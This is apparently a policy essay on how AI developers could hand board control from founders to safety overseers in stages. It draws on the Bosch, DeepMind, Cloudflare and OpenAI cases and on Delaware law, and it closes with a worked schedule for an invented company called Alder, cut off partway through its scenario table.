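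Bosch's foundation receives dividends and spends them on charitable work, but it has transferred its votes to the trust. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* explains that this keeps the charity out of business decisions. The trust resembles a body of safety overseers in that it casts most of the votes and owns almost none of the capital, although Bosch describes its task as protecting the company's long-term existence and financial independence, not protecting outsiders from the company. OpenAI's foundation, by contrast, both owns a large stake in the company and chooses its directors. A fall in OpenAI's value would reduce what the foundation can give away, so it has a reason to hesitate over a costly delay.

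Votes and capital also moved on different timetables at Bosch. The trust has had most of the votes since 1964, but the family kept part of the capital for decades. In December 2020 the family announced it would give nearly all of its remaining 7.4% to two nonprofit bodies. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Bosch Family Restructures Stake in Robert Bosch GmbH* (2020) describes this as the end of a transfer that began in 1964. The family kept 0.001% of the capital, which still carries about 7% of the votes. AI founders who worry about losing their fortunes could give up control early and keep their shares for much longer.

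The long wait had one clear benefit: the trust grew out of the executors' own committee, so it began with people who had been carrying out Bosch's wishes for years. But the design had two faults. The executors could choose a structure that gave lasting power to a successor of their own committee, which is a conflict of interest even if they chose well. The will also left room for dispute. In a history of the company, Erker covers the years from 1953 to 1964 under the question "Who decides what the will means?" An engineering company could survive eleven years of such uncertainty, but an AI developer might train several generations of models in that time, so its charter should name someone to settle these questions within weeks.

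### DeepMind's search for independence, 2014 to 2021

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI developer, in January 2014 for $600 million. DeepMind's founders wanted Google's money and computing power without giving Google control of any AGI they built. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind developed. Hodson relied on an anonymous source for these terms, and DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about them. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board, but neither company had published the members' names.

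If that account is right, DeepMind had a capability trigger several years before OpenAI and Microsoft did. But the public never learned what test would show that AGI existed, or who would apply it. The Ethics Board would also get its main power only later, so its members had little chance to practise using it. Meanwhile, Google owned the company, paid for its research and could reorganize it.

The health division showed how little protection an advisory body gives. DeepMind had set up a panel of outside experts to review the division's work with hospital patients' data. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 over concerns that the panel was window-dressing. People familiar with the event told Hodson that Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director and that Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder in charge, had scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The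 panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that it had delivered "more radical governance" than Bracken expected, because its members could speak openly and had no duty of confidentiality. In November 2018 Google absorbed the division anyway, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice.

DeepMind's founders also spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, and one idea was a structure that nonprofit groups use. Google ended the talks in April 2021. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff on a video call, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal's report. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research instead.

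Hassabis still had some informal power, because many researchers felt more loyal to him than to Google, which did not want them to leave for a rival (Hodson, 2019). But a founder can't pass that kind of power to a successor, and it can fade. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, and Google did not replace him. The new head of operations reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes engineers who saw this as a loss of independence. Google disputed that power was moving to its headquarters and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and freedom in research. DeepMind has no outside body with the votes to hold Google to that promise.

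### Why two of the handovers were completed

| | Internet naming | Bosch | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written terms | Published conditions | Three structures outlined in a will | An unpublished agreement, reportedly |
| Who judged the terms | NTIA | The executors | Nobody named in public |
| Successor body | ICANN, which already did the work | A trust that grew out of the executors' committee | An ethics board with no known decisions |
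| Could the holder decline? | Yes, but it had to extend its contract to stay | No, the founder was dead | Yes, by doing nothing |
| Result | Complete in two and a half years | Votes moved after 22 years | No independent structure after seven years |

Publishing the terms made a difference. Anyone could compare ICANN's plan with NTIA's conditions and complain if the agency ignored them. DeepMind reportedly had written terms too, but these were not enough, because outsiders had never seen the agreement and could not tell whether Google was keeping it.

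In the internet handover, NTIA was a useful certifier even though it was judging whether to give up its own role. This worked because the government had wanted to step back for years, and because several other agencies and outside experts took part in the review. An AI developer's founders may be much less eager to give up control, so they should not certify their own handover.

The holder's freedom to decline the handover probably mattered most. No law required NTIA to leave, but its contract had an end date, so it had to act publicly each time it wanted to stay. Google could keep control of DeepMind by doing nothing. A phased transfer should work like NTIA's contract: the overseers receive their next seats on the date in the charter unless someone with the authority to postpone the step does so and gives reasons.

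Three cases are too few to show how much each feature contributed. Google also had far more to lose than NTIA did, and it might have refused a better-designed agreement in 2014. If it had, DeepMind's founders would at least have found out while they could still turn down the sale.

### Practice before power

Overseers can start as board observers, who attend meetings, read the papers and speak, but can't vote. At least two future overseers should observe both the full board and its safety committee for several months before they gain any seats. Directors sometimes ask observers to leave while the board takes legal advice, and a board that dislikes its observers could do this often. The minutes should therefore record each exclusion and the reason.

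Observers usually have to keep what they learn confidential, so they lose the freedom to speak that Huppert valued in DeepMind's health panel. If they also can't vote, they would have hardly any influence. A good compromise would let them publish a short statement at fixed intervals on whether the company had given them what they asked for, without revealing what that was.

The overseers also need access to safety information, and the best way to test that access is to use it. Each month they could request something specific, such as the raw test results of an unreleased model, a list of recent security incidents or a private interview with a safety researcher. Someone should record how long each answer takes, because a company that needs six weeks to produce test results during a quiet period is unlikely to produce them in two days during an emergency.

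The future overseers could rehearse decisions using a process modelled on the 90-day test of the root zone. Whenever the board considers a major release, they could receive the same papers and record their own decision before learning the board's. In the root zone test, identical results meant success because NTIA's step involved no judgement. Release decisions require judgement, so some disagreement is healthy, and overseers who always agree with the founders may be adding nothing. The two groups should look for disagreements that neither can explain, since these often mean that one group lacked information.

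Rehearsals are better at exposing gaps in procedure than at measuring judgement. A group of overseers that would mishandle one decision in ten would still get through ten rehearsals without a mistake about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and a developer may not make many more than ten major releases in a year. The founders should have no right to use the overseers' practice decisions as evidence that the overseers are unfit, or the overseers will copy the board's decisions.

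Some rehearsals should cover emergencies, such as a weekend when someone steals a model's weights or the chief executive refuses to stop a release. The overseers should also rehearse dismissing the chief executive. Such a rehearsal might have exposed the gaps in the OpenAI directors' plan in 2023. Overseers should run this exercise privately with their own lawyers, because a chief executive who hears about it may mistake it for a real plan.

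Future overseers will need staff for all of this, because they are likely to have other jobs and can't read hundreds of pages of test results each month by themselves. A small staff should start work before the first rehearsal, under contract to the overseers' own body. The company's safety researchers would be obvious recruits, but anyone who hopes to return to a well-paid job there has a reason to go easy on the company. A two-year ban on returning would reduce that problem, though it would also make hiring harder.

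### A readiness check that cannot become an indefinite delay

Founders can use any test of readiness as an excuse to delay the transfer. If overseers must have "adequate access to information" before they gain a majority, for example, the company can postpone that step by withholding information. The charter should therefore separate what the overseers must do from what the company must do, and only the overseers' own failures should delay a step.

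| What should be in place | Who is responsible | If it is missing on the transfer date |
|---|---|---|
| Directors who have agreed to serve | Overseers | An outside body named in the charter fills the seats |
| Technical staff and lawyers | Overseers | One short extension |
| Money in a separate account | Company | The transfer goes ahead, and the company still owes the money |
| Working access to test results | Company | The transfer goes ahead |
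| Rehearsals | Both | One short extension, unless the company caused the delay |

Someone with no stake in the answer should carry out the check. It needs less technical skill than certifying a capability, so a retired judge or a small panel of governance experts could do it. Like NTIA, the reviewer should turn broad conditions into specific questions and give a reason for each answer. The reviewer should report about three months before the transfer date, leaving time to fix what is missing.

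The number of extensions needs a limit. Suppose that each review has a probability *p* of postponing the transfer by another *k* months. Without a limit, the expected delay is

*k* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

If *k* is six months and *p* is 80%, the expected delay is two years. If the founders persuade the panel to be a little stricter and *p* rises to 90%, the expected delay grows to four and a half years. With a limit of one extension, the expected delay is only 4.8 months in the first case and 5.4 in the second, so the founders would gain very little by influencing the panel. NTIA's options would have allowed three more years of delay after the first extension, which would be far too long at a leading AI developer.

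The strongest objection to a firm limit is that unprepared overseers may take control and do damage. Inexperienced directors will probably leave most decisions to management, so the greatest danger is a badly planned dismissal of the chief executive. The charter could let overseers who still fail the check after their one extension take their seats and block a release by an ordinary majority. Until they passed, however, dismissing the chief executive would need five votes out of seven, so the four appointees would have to persuade one other director. This restriction should also end on a fixed date, perhaps a year later, whether or not they have passed.

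## Keeping the agreement from being reopened

Limiting extensions stops founders from delaying a transfer under the agreed terms, but they can still try to change the terms while they hold control. By the transfer date, the company may be worth many times more than when they signed, so they would have more to lose by giving up control. Investors who joined later may never have wanted the founders to promise a transfer.

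### The hold-up problem

Economists call this a hold-up problem. One party, relying on a deal, makes an investment it can't undo, and the other then demands better terms. Oliver Hart and John Moore studied it in several papers, including *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988).

Suppose a supplier spends $60 on a machine that makes parts for a single buyer. The parts are worth $100 to that buyer and $10 to anyone else, and the two agree on a price of $80. Once the machine exists, the buyer complains about the quality, which no court can easily judge, and refuses to pay. The supplier would now accept anything above $10, so the two have $90 to bargain over. If they split it evenly, the supplier gets $55, less than the machine cost. A supplier who foresees this won't build the machine.

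In a phased transfer, the overseers are in the supplier's position. They accept founder control in the early years in return for power later, and they can't get those years back if the founders change their minds.

A threat to leave can have the same effect. In *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (1994), Hart and Moore describe a project that is worth much less without the entrepreneur who runs it. The lender can seize the assets but can't make the entrepreneur work, so it may have to accept less than the contract promised. An AI developer's founders and leading researchers can make the same threat, and a new investor can apply similar pressure by withholding money that the developer has already committed to spend.

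Renegotiation in these models benefits everyone at the table, but the public has no seat there. Founders and investors will try to reopen a transfer when

*p* × *S* > *C*,

where *S* is their joint gain from dropping it, *p* is the chance that the change survives the necessary votes and lawsuits, and *C* is the cost of trying. If *S* is $2 billion and *C* is $100 million, a chance of just over 5% is enough. The harm to everyone else doesn't appear in the inequality. Extra paperwork and legal fees increase *C*, but hardly matter at a company this valuable. A good protection reduces *p*, by requiring the agreement of someone who has no share in *S*.

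### Ways around the schedule

The most direct way to reopen the agreement is to amend the charter. The overseers can normally veto an amendment that would reduce the rights of their class of stock, but that veto may not cover a merger. A company can merge with a shell company and come out with a new charter that omits the overseers' class. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), Delaware's Supreme Court let preferred stockholders vote on a merger of this kind because their veto covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". In an earlier case, stockholders whose veto lacked those words had no vote.

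Moving to another state raises the same problem. In 2024, the advertising company The Trade Desk proposed to become a Nevada corporation through a procedure called conversion. Its charter required a two-thirds vote for certain amendments, but the court held that a simple majority could approve the conversion (the opinion is on Leagle). The travel site TripAdvisor planned a similar move using its controlling stockholder's votes, without an independent committee or a separate vote of the other shareholders. In *Palkon v. Maffei*, Vice Chancellor Laster let shareholders challenge that move, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed him in 2025. A designer should therefore make every veto and supermajority requirement apply to mergers, conversions and moves to another state.

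A company can also shift votes by buying back shares. A founder with 48 of 100 votes gains a majority if the company buys back shares carrying five of the other 52. *Chancery Pushes Forward SaaS Co. Share Buyback Suit* (Montgomery, 2025) reports a challenge to a software company's buyback, which shareholders saw as restoring a co-founder's majority without the co-founder paying for it.

New financing often comes with new terms. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Guilbeau v. Footprint International Holdco, Inc* (2026), investors challenged a financing that had removed the protections of their Class A stock. According to a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the lead investors had allocated 90% of the round in advance, while the others had three weeks to decide and could see the company's data only after subscribing. Over the previous two years, the company had also made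 a series of undisclosed amendments to its governance agreements. Each was technically authorized, but together they ended the Class A protections. The court was ruling on motions to dismiss, so it had to assume that the investors' allegations were true. The allegations still illustrate why overseers need to see every amendment, however minor it looks.

A promise to write the protections down later is even weaker. At Session, two co-founders gave up some of their equity because the other two promised an agreement that would protect minority holders. The restructuring gave the chief executive and her supporter a majority, and the agreement never came. The chief executive later dismissed the two who had given up equity and had the company buy their shares for a trivial sum. According to the Delaware trial opinion, they won their claim over the shares but lost their claims of fraud and breach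 of duty. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed that result in June 2026 (*Foley v. Session Corp*). Overseers' rights should therefore be legally complete before the founders receive what they are getting in exchange.

Founders may not need to change any documents if they can influence who the overseers are, or if staff and suppliers can make the overseers' decisions impossible to carry out, as happened at OpenAI in 2023.

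### Cloudflare's founders and the Delaware court

By early 2026 the founders of Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, were close to losing their voting majority. In February the company had 317.6 million Class A shares and 34.4 million Class B shares, according to a filing reproduced by Equibles (2026). Class B shares have ten votes each and belong mainly to the founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn. Class B had 52% of the votes and 9.8% of the stock.

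In dual-class companies, a high-vote share normally becomes an ordinary one when its holder sells it. On that basis, the Class B holders would have lost their voting majority by selling about 2.4 million shares, or 7% of their holding. Cloudflare could also have ended their majority by issuing about 26.5 million new Class A shares, for instance to pay staff.

Cloudflare's board proposed to create a non-voting Class C stock and to let the founders exchange shares for a new preferred stock, according to Quartr's *Cloudflare (NET) Proxy filing summary* (2026). *Controllers Unbound* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2026) explains how non-voting stock helps a founder keep control. Suppose a founder owns 20 of a company's 100 shares. The founder's shares carry ten votes each and the rest carry one. The company then gives every holder one non-voting share for each share they own. The founder can sell all 20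 new shares, reducing their stake from 20% to 10% of the company, and still keep 71% of the votes.

Two shareholders sued in June, claiming that the founders could sell about $3.6 billion of Class C stock without losing any voting power and could keep control with as little as 2% of the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026). Law360's *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan* reports that Cloudflare defended the plan as a fair way to keep its longtime leaders engaged. This defense is a milder form of the threat in Hart and Moore's paper on debt, since it implies that the founders might do less, or leave, without new terms.

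A committee of independent directors had reviewed the plan, and Delaware law now gives such committees a lot of weight. In March 2025 the state changed its rules to discourage companies from incorporating elsewhere. Sidley's *Strayed from the Path* explains that a conflicted transaction is now protected if disinterested directors approve it on good information, in good faith and without gross negligence. An informed, uncoerced vote of disinterested stockholders also protects it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware's Revised DGCL § 144* (2026) explains that a court can then neither block the transaction nor award damages. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the new rules in February 2026.

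Laster nevertheless blocked the plan in October. Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization* reports that he found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove the committee had acted to appease the founders rather than advance the company's interests.

The fullest public account of Laster's reasoning comes from two critics, Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court*. By their account, he accepted that the directors were independent and not negligent, and that their process had "all the outward signs of diligent and careful effort". But he doubted their good faith, partly because of the board's use of the messaging app Signal and the chief executive's hot temper. He inferred that the committee had a "controlled mindset", meaning it was serving the founders when it should have been bargaining with them.

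Sonnenfeld and Tian argue that this stretches the law, because bad faith requires knowing misconduct. Delaware's Supreme Court held in a 2006 case about Disney that gross negligence alone is not bad faith, and in 2009 that directors who merely "failed to do all that they should have" had not been disloyal. Sonnenfeld and Tian add that the legislature passed the 2025 law to make courts defer more to independent boards, and that Laster's reading defeats that purpose.

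They are right that the standard is hard to predict, because a board can't easily prove that it was not afraid of a founder. But good faith is one of the statute's conditions, and a 142-page opinion probably rests on more than the use of Signal and a founder's bad temper. Cedar News' *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg Law story, mentions allegations that Prince may have bullied the board. Directors with no financial ties to a founder can work hard and still believe that their job is to keep the founder happy. Approval by independent directors is therefore weak protection on its own for a phased transfer, whatever the courts decide about Cloudflare.

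Laster allowed an immediate appeal, and by 19 November Cloudflare had asked the Supreme Court to revive the plan in an expedited case. Law professor Anat Alon-Beck thinks the lawsuit could determine whether deals that entrench founders still get traditional judicial review (Case Western Reserve University, *Law's Alon-Beck said Cloudflare stock case points to corporate overhaul’s blind spots*, 2026).

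Meta, which develops its own AI models, faces a similar dispute. Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that investors have sued over a restructuring that they say would let Mark Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars in shares without giving up control. The plan involves non-voting shares, as did the one Facebook attempted in 2016 and later abandoned. The court has set a hearing for January, according to Law360. Bebchuk and Kastiel expect the looser law to let controllers remove sunset provisions as well. Removing them will become easier if the Supreme Court sides with Cloudflare.

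Safety overseers can't count on lawsuits like these. The plaintiffs are shareholders who object to founders having so many votes for so little money. If founders and investors agreed to weaken the overseers, perhaps no shareholder would want to sue. Overseers who hold a share can sue as shareholders, but only if they have legal funding that the company can't cut off.

### OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2025

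New investment led OpenAI to reopen a promise that had already taken effect. Since 2019, OpenAI had capped investors' returns and promised everything above the caps to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI published a plan to change all of this. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would receive shares in it to fund charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. OpenAI explained that investors supplying so much capital needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". The contracts for a $6.6 billion round in October 2024 already let investors ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round that could shrink to $20 billion if the restructuring was not complete by the end of the year.

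The nonprofit's directors could have refused, but they supported the plan. Nearly all of them had joined after staff and Microsoft forced out most of the previous board in 2023. Requiring overseers' consent provides little protection once the people they are meant to check have influenced who the overseers are.

People outside OpenAI resisted the plan. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued to stop it and led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The board rejected the offer. In April 2025 former employees, AI researchers and legal scholars published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, whose signatories included Oliver Hart. The letter asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in charge, arguing that the nonprofit's control gave the public protection that shares could not replace.

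The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had power over the plan because they supervise charities in their states. On 5 May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October, after the attorneys general had agreed not to oppose it.

| | Before | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
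|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the company | The nonprofit | The company's own board, with the nonprofit as a shareholder | The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes the directors |
| The nonprofit's financial claim | Everything above the investors' caps | Shares, at a value set by independent advisers | About 26%, and a right to more if the company's value rises enough |
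| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| Who has the last word on a risky release | The nonprofit's board | The company | A safety committee of the foundation, which can halt it |

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, published the conditions. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security. The chair of the safety committee sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, and can observe the company's board meetings. OpenAI must give Jennings advance notice of significant changes to how the company is governed.

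The foundation kept its main powers over safety but lost its claim to most of the profits if OpenAI became very successful. Whether it will use those powers is uncertain, since most of its directors also sat on the company's board and so supervised themselves. The conditions gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board.

The attorneys general could hold out because SoftBank's deadline pressured OpenAI, not them. They had no shares to lose, and staff could not threaten to leave them for a rival. The plan had also been public for ten months, which gave opponents time to organize. But attorneys general are elected officials with many other duties, and they lost much of their leverage when they let the deal close. An AI developer that has never been a charity may have no official in this position.

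### Comparing the protections

| Protection | What it can stop | How the parties could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate class vote | Charter amendments that harm the overseers' rights | A merger or conversion, unless the charter covers them |
| Rising supermajority | Changes that only some shareholders want | Founders and investors vote together |
| Consent of the overseers | Any listed action, such as a share issue or a move to another state | Friendly appointments, or threats to cut the overseers' funding |
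| Outside enforcer | Deals that everyone inside the company likes | Withholding information, or waiting until the enforcer runs out of money |
| Notice period | Secret or rushed changes | Waiting for it to end |

A **class vote** is the best place to start because it doesn't require a judge to assess anyone's motives. It should be in the charter, not just in a contract. In *Wagner v. BRP* (2024), a Delaware court held that a company's contract could not require its founder's approval for decisions about senior officers. The legislature has since given companies more freedom to sign such contracts, but a later legislature could take that freedom away. A contract can still repeat the charter's terms and add remedies, such as a payment to the overseers if the company breaks those terms.

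A **supermajority** requirement protects the agreement only if the voters needed to reach it disagree about changing it. Suppose the founders have 50.1% of the votes and a change to the overseers' powers needs 85%. If the founders are in favour, the change needs about 70% of the remaining votes. Investors holding that many votes may well agree if the overseers have just delayed a profitable model. Excluding the founders' votes would stop them from dominating the count, but the investors would still gain from the change. A threshold that rises over time, like the one in Anthropic's 2023 design, makes it easier to fix flaws early. The founders have most reason to object when the overseers gain the most power, so the threshold should reach its highest level before then.

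**Consent of the overseers** covers more than charter amendments, so it closes many of the side routes, but someone may win over the overseers. One remedy is to bar them from selling their power. The foundation that controls the drug company Novo Nordisk can't sell its control shares because its own charter forbids it, as the investment firm Variant's *AI Governance* points out. The ban should also cover giving up a veto in return for money, a donation or a future job.

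An **outside enforcer** is the only one of these protections that still works when founders, investors and overseers all want the same bad change, as they apparently did at OpenAI in 2024. A developer that isn't a charity can appoint one through its trust. The enforcer needs the right to see proposed changes and ask a court to block them, and a legal fund the company pays for in advance. It should not be the company or its stockholders, who may want the change themselves.

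A **notice period** makes the other protections more useful, though it doesn't prevent changes by itself. A hold-up usually depends on a deadline, such as a payment due this month or an investor who will walk away on Friday. If a change to the transfer can't take effect for a year, an investor gains much less by demanding it as a condition of providing urgent cash.

A designer should combine at least the class vote, the enforcer and the notice period. Overseers can lose their independence and an enforcer can run short of money, but both are less likely to happen in the same year than either is alone.

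### Votes to extend founder control

Some companies let shareholders decide whether founders keep control for longer, as The Trade Desk did in 2020. Its founder, Jeff Green, was going to lose his extra votes once the high-vote shares fell below a tenth of the stock. A committee of three directors negotiated with him to replace that threshold with a date in 2025, and shareholders with no ties to him approved the change. A shareholder sued, claiming that the committee had a "controlled mindset", meaning that it deferred to Green. The Delaware court disagreed in a published opinion. The law firm Wilson Sonsini summarizes the court's view as being that directors can honestly believe a founder's continued control is "optimal".

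Shareholders approved another extension before the 2025 deadline arrived. Each extension may have been reasonable by itself, but a deadline can't serve as a backstop if it is extended whenever it gets close.

*Extending Dual Class Stock* proposes that the original charter set the conditions for any extension of the founder's control, with shareholders unaffiliated with the founder voting on whether to extend it. Setting the conditions in advance is better than improvising them under pressure from a founder who may leave. The vote also lets shareholders keep a founder in control who is still doing well, which a fixed end date would not allow.

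The proposal makes sense for ordinary companies, because the shareholders who vote are also the people who gain or lose. When control is passing to safety overseers, the shareholders are choosing between a founder who may want growth and overseers who may slow it down. Their vote is useful evidence about the company's commercial interests, but it shouldn't settle the question.

A charter for an AI developer could keep the shareholder vote as a first step, and then require approval from a neutral outside body. The company should hold the shareholder vote at least a year before the transfer date, on that question alone, and disclose anything it has promised in return for support. The charter should allow one extension of no more than a year. If the shareholders or the outside body don't approve, or the company holds the shareholder vote late, the transfer should go ahead on the original date.

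### Leaving room for repairs

All these protections also preserve mistakes. A charter might rely on a capability test that stops working, name a certifier that closes, or set a funding threshold that inflation makes meaningless. The law can also change, as Delaware's did in 2024 and 2025, and a clause that was harmless under the old rules may become harmful.

Overseers with a veto can also use it to extract concessions. If the company needs their consent to replace a broken test, they might refuse until they get another board seat. Even if they believed the extra seat would make the world safer, the company would have good reason never to trust such an arrangement again.

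The charter can avoid much of this by treating changes differently according to their effect:

| Effect of the change | Who should have to agree |
|---|---|
| Moves control sooner, or adds to the overseers' powers | The board, an ordinary majority of shareholders, and the overseers |
| Repairs a term without shifting power | The board and the overseers; if the overseers refuse, an outside arbiter can approve it |
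| Delays the transfer, or reduces the overseers' powers | The overseers, the outside enforcer and a supermajority of shareholders, with a second vote a year later |

People will argue about which row a change belongs in. Founders will describe a delay as a repair, for instance by proposing a "better" test that the AI is less likely to pass. The arbiter should choose the row before any vote, and choose the strictest one if the change's effect is unclear. The existing trigger and backstop date should stay in force meanwhile, so that the dispute can't delay the transfer.

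A year's wait would be dangerous for a company about to run out of cash. The charter should let it borrow or sell shares immediately and give lenders collateral, but not seats or votes that belong to the overseers. Some lenders will refuse on those terms. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping a cash reserve large enough to last through the notice period, although that would be very expensive at the rate the leading companies spend.

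Forbidding all changes would be a mistake. If founders and investors see no lawful way to fix a serious problem, they have more reason to move the staff and technology to a new company, as Microsoft offered to do in 2023. The overseers would then have full legal rights over a company with few staff and little technology. A slow, public procedure for making changes gives founders and investors a reason to stay and argue their case.

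## A worked transfer schedule tested against five scenarios

The schedule in this example is for Alder, an invented AI developer that is somewhat behind the leading companies. Every number about Alder is an assumption, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and a real designer would need better estimates. On the day everyone signs:

- Alder's board has seven seats. The five founders hold a class of stock that elects five directors, and investors elect the other two.
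- Founders have 30% of the general vote, employees 20% and investors 50%. The overseers have no general vote, but from the first day their own class of stock can veto changes to the schedule.
- Alder's best model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person one working day. This task length doubles every six months.
- Alder has raised $1 billion.
- An outside evaluator needs three months to certify that a model has reached a capability level. An auditor needs one month to certify the money raised.

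### The schedule

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' seats | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Investors' seats | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Overseers' seats | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Overseers' new powers | Delay a release by 60 days | Veto releases, sales of model weights and changes to the safety policy | Replace the chief executive |
| Capability warning (task length) | 2 working days | 4 working days | 16 working days |
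| Total money raised | $2 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| Wait after certification | None | 3 months | 6 months |
| Backstop date | Month 9 | Month 18 | Month 30 |
| Preparation | Two observers on the board, and money in a separate account | Technical staff, working access to test results, three rehearsed release decisions | Four directors ready to serve, a rehearsed emergency, a completed readiness check |

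A stage takes effect on its backstop date, or earlier if someone has certified the capability warning or the funding level and the waiting period is over. In the second stage, any two of the three groups can outvote the third, so the founders lose sole control a year before the overseers could gain it if the stages take effect on their backstop dates.

The funding level needs two extra rules. The first is that funding alone can't move the final stage earlier than month 18, because a single round can pass every level at once. Anthropic (2026) received about $117.6 billion before fees from its November listing and the private sale alongside it, nearly twenty times the $6 billion in its old trigger.

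The second rule is to count money when it arrives, not when someone promises it. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that share purchases by Google and the chip company AMD turned $12.5 billion of promised financing into cash. A trigger that counted both promises and cash would have counted that money twice. Alder's total also includes equipment that a supplier provides on credit, since a loan of chips can make a training run possible, just as cash can.

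### Choosing the final backstop date

Suppose that founder control is worth 16 units a year to Alder at the start. This benefit falls in a straight line to zero over six years, roughly in keeping with the evidence from dual-class companies. The expected harm from unchecked founder control starts at 1 unit a year and doubles annually. Control should move after *t* years, where

16 × (1 − *t*/6) = 2^*t*.

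At three years, both sides equal 8. Before that, founder control does more good than harm, and afterwards it does more harm than good.

If capability grows twice as fast, harm doubles every six months and the right-hand side becomes 4^*t*. The lines now cross at 1.75 years, or 21 months, when both are about 11.3. Doubling the pace brings the date forward by 15 months but doesn't halve the wait, because the founders are still contributing a lot that early.

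| Assumption changed | When control should move |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 years |
| Harm doubles every six months | 1.75 years |
| Harm doubles every two years | 4.3 years |
| Harm starts twice as high | 2.3 years |
| Overseers would prevent only half of the harm | 3.6 years |
| Founder benefit lasts twelve years | 3.5 years |

The pace of AI makes the most difference here, and nobody can predict it well, while the length of the founder benefit has the most research behind it but makes the least difference. The starting ratio of 16 to 1 is the hardest number to defend, since it compares a benefit to shareholders with a harm to the public. Founders would probably choose a higher ratio, but even at 64 to 1, control should move after 4.2 years.

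A designer who doesn't know the pace has to choose one date for several possible futures. Suppose harm is equally likely to double every year or every six months. After two years, the expected harm is the average of 4 and 16, which is 10, and the founder benefit is 10.7. The best single date is just over two years, well before the midpoint between the best dates for each case, because harm is so much greater in the faster case.

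Alder also has a capability trigger, so the backstop only matters if that trigger hasn't fired. Assuming the trigger would miss the faster pace one time in six, the slower pace is six times as likely as the faster one if month 30 arrives without a trigger. Expected harm is then (6 × 5.7 + 32)/7, or about 9.4, and the founder benefit is 9.3. Alder sets its backstop at 30 months because the two are nearly equal at that point. A designer who trusts the trigger less should choose an earlier date.

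The model leaves out the overseers' vetoes, which should prevent some harm before the overseers have a majority. If the vetoes work, that is a reason to set a slightly later date.

### Who can undo the plan

An amendment to Alder's charter needs enough of the general vote. The table assumes that each group votes as a bloc.

| Who votes for the change | Share of votes | More than 50% | At least 75% | At least 85% |
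|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 50% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Founders and employees | 50% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Employees and investors | 70% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Founders and investors | 80% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| All three | 100% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Any of these, with a separate vote for the overseers' class | | Needs the overseers | Needs the overseers | Needs the overseers |

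The first two rows depend on the charter's amendment threshold being "more than 50%". If it were "at least 50%", investors could amend the charter by themselves.

Raising the threshold from 75% to 85% gives a veto to only one more group, the employees. This is useful because founders and investors are the most likely allies against the overseers, but the veto is easy to overcome. Founders and investors need only another five points, or a quarter of the employees' votes, and could offer staff a chance to sell their shares in exchange for those votes.

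Issuing new shares can remove the employees' veto even if no employee changes their mind. If investors buy new voting shares equal to a third of those that exist, the employees' portion of the vote falls from 20% to 15%, leaving founders and investors with exactly 85%. For a fast-growing developer, this might take one or two funding rounds.

The charter should also say that the percentages refer to all outstanding votes, not just those cast. In a case published by the Delaware Courts, a company told shareholders an amendment would pass if more shares voted for it than against it, although its charter mentioned a majority of all outstanding votes. At Alder, counting only votes cast would let founders and investors reach 85% unless about 71% of the employees' shares voted against them.

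Alder's charter applies the 85% threshold to all outstanding votes and requires a separate vote of the overseers' class. Six of the seven directors must also approve any change to the schedule, and no change can take effect for a year. The board rule doesn't protect the overseers in the first stage, because the other six directors can approve a change without them. It starts to protect them in the second stage, when they have two seats.

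### Five scenarios

The last three scenarios assume that task length doubles every six months, as Alder expected.

| Scenario | What fires | Who controls the board |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid growth: task length doubles every three months | Capability warnings in months 3, 6 and 12 | Founders until month 12, nobody until month 21, then the overseers |
| Slow growth: task length doubles once a year | The backstops | Founders until month 18, nobody until month 30, then the overseers |
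| Cash crisis in month 20 | The funding level for the final stage | Nobody at first, perhaps investors for a few months, then the overseers from month 27 |
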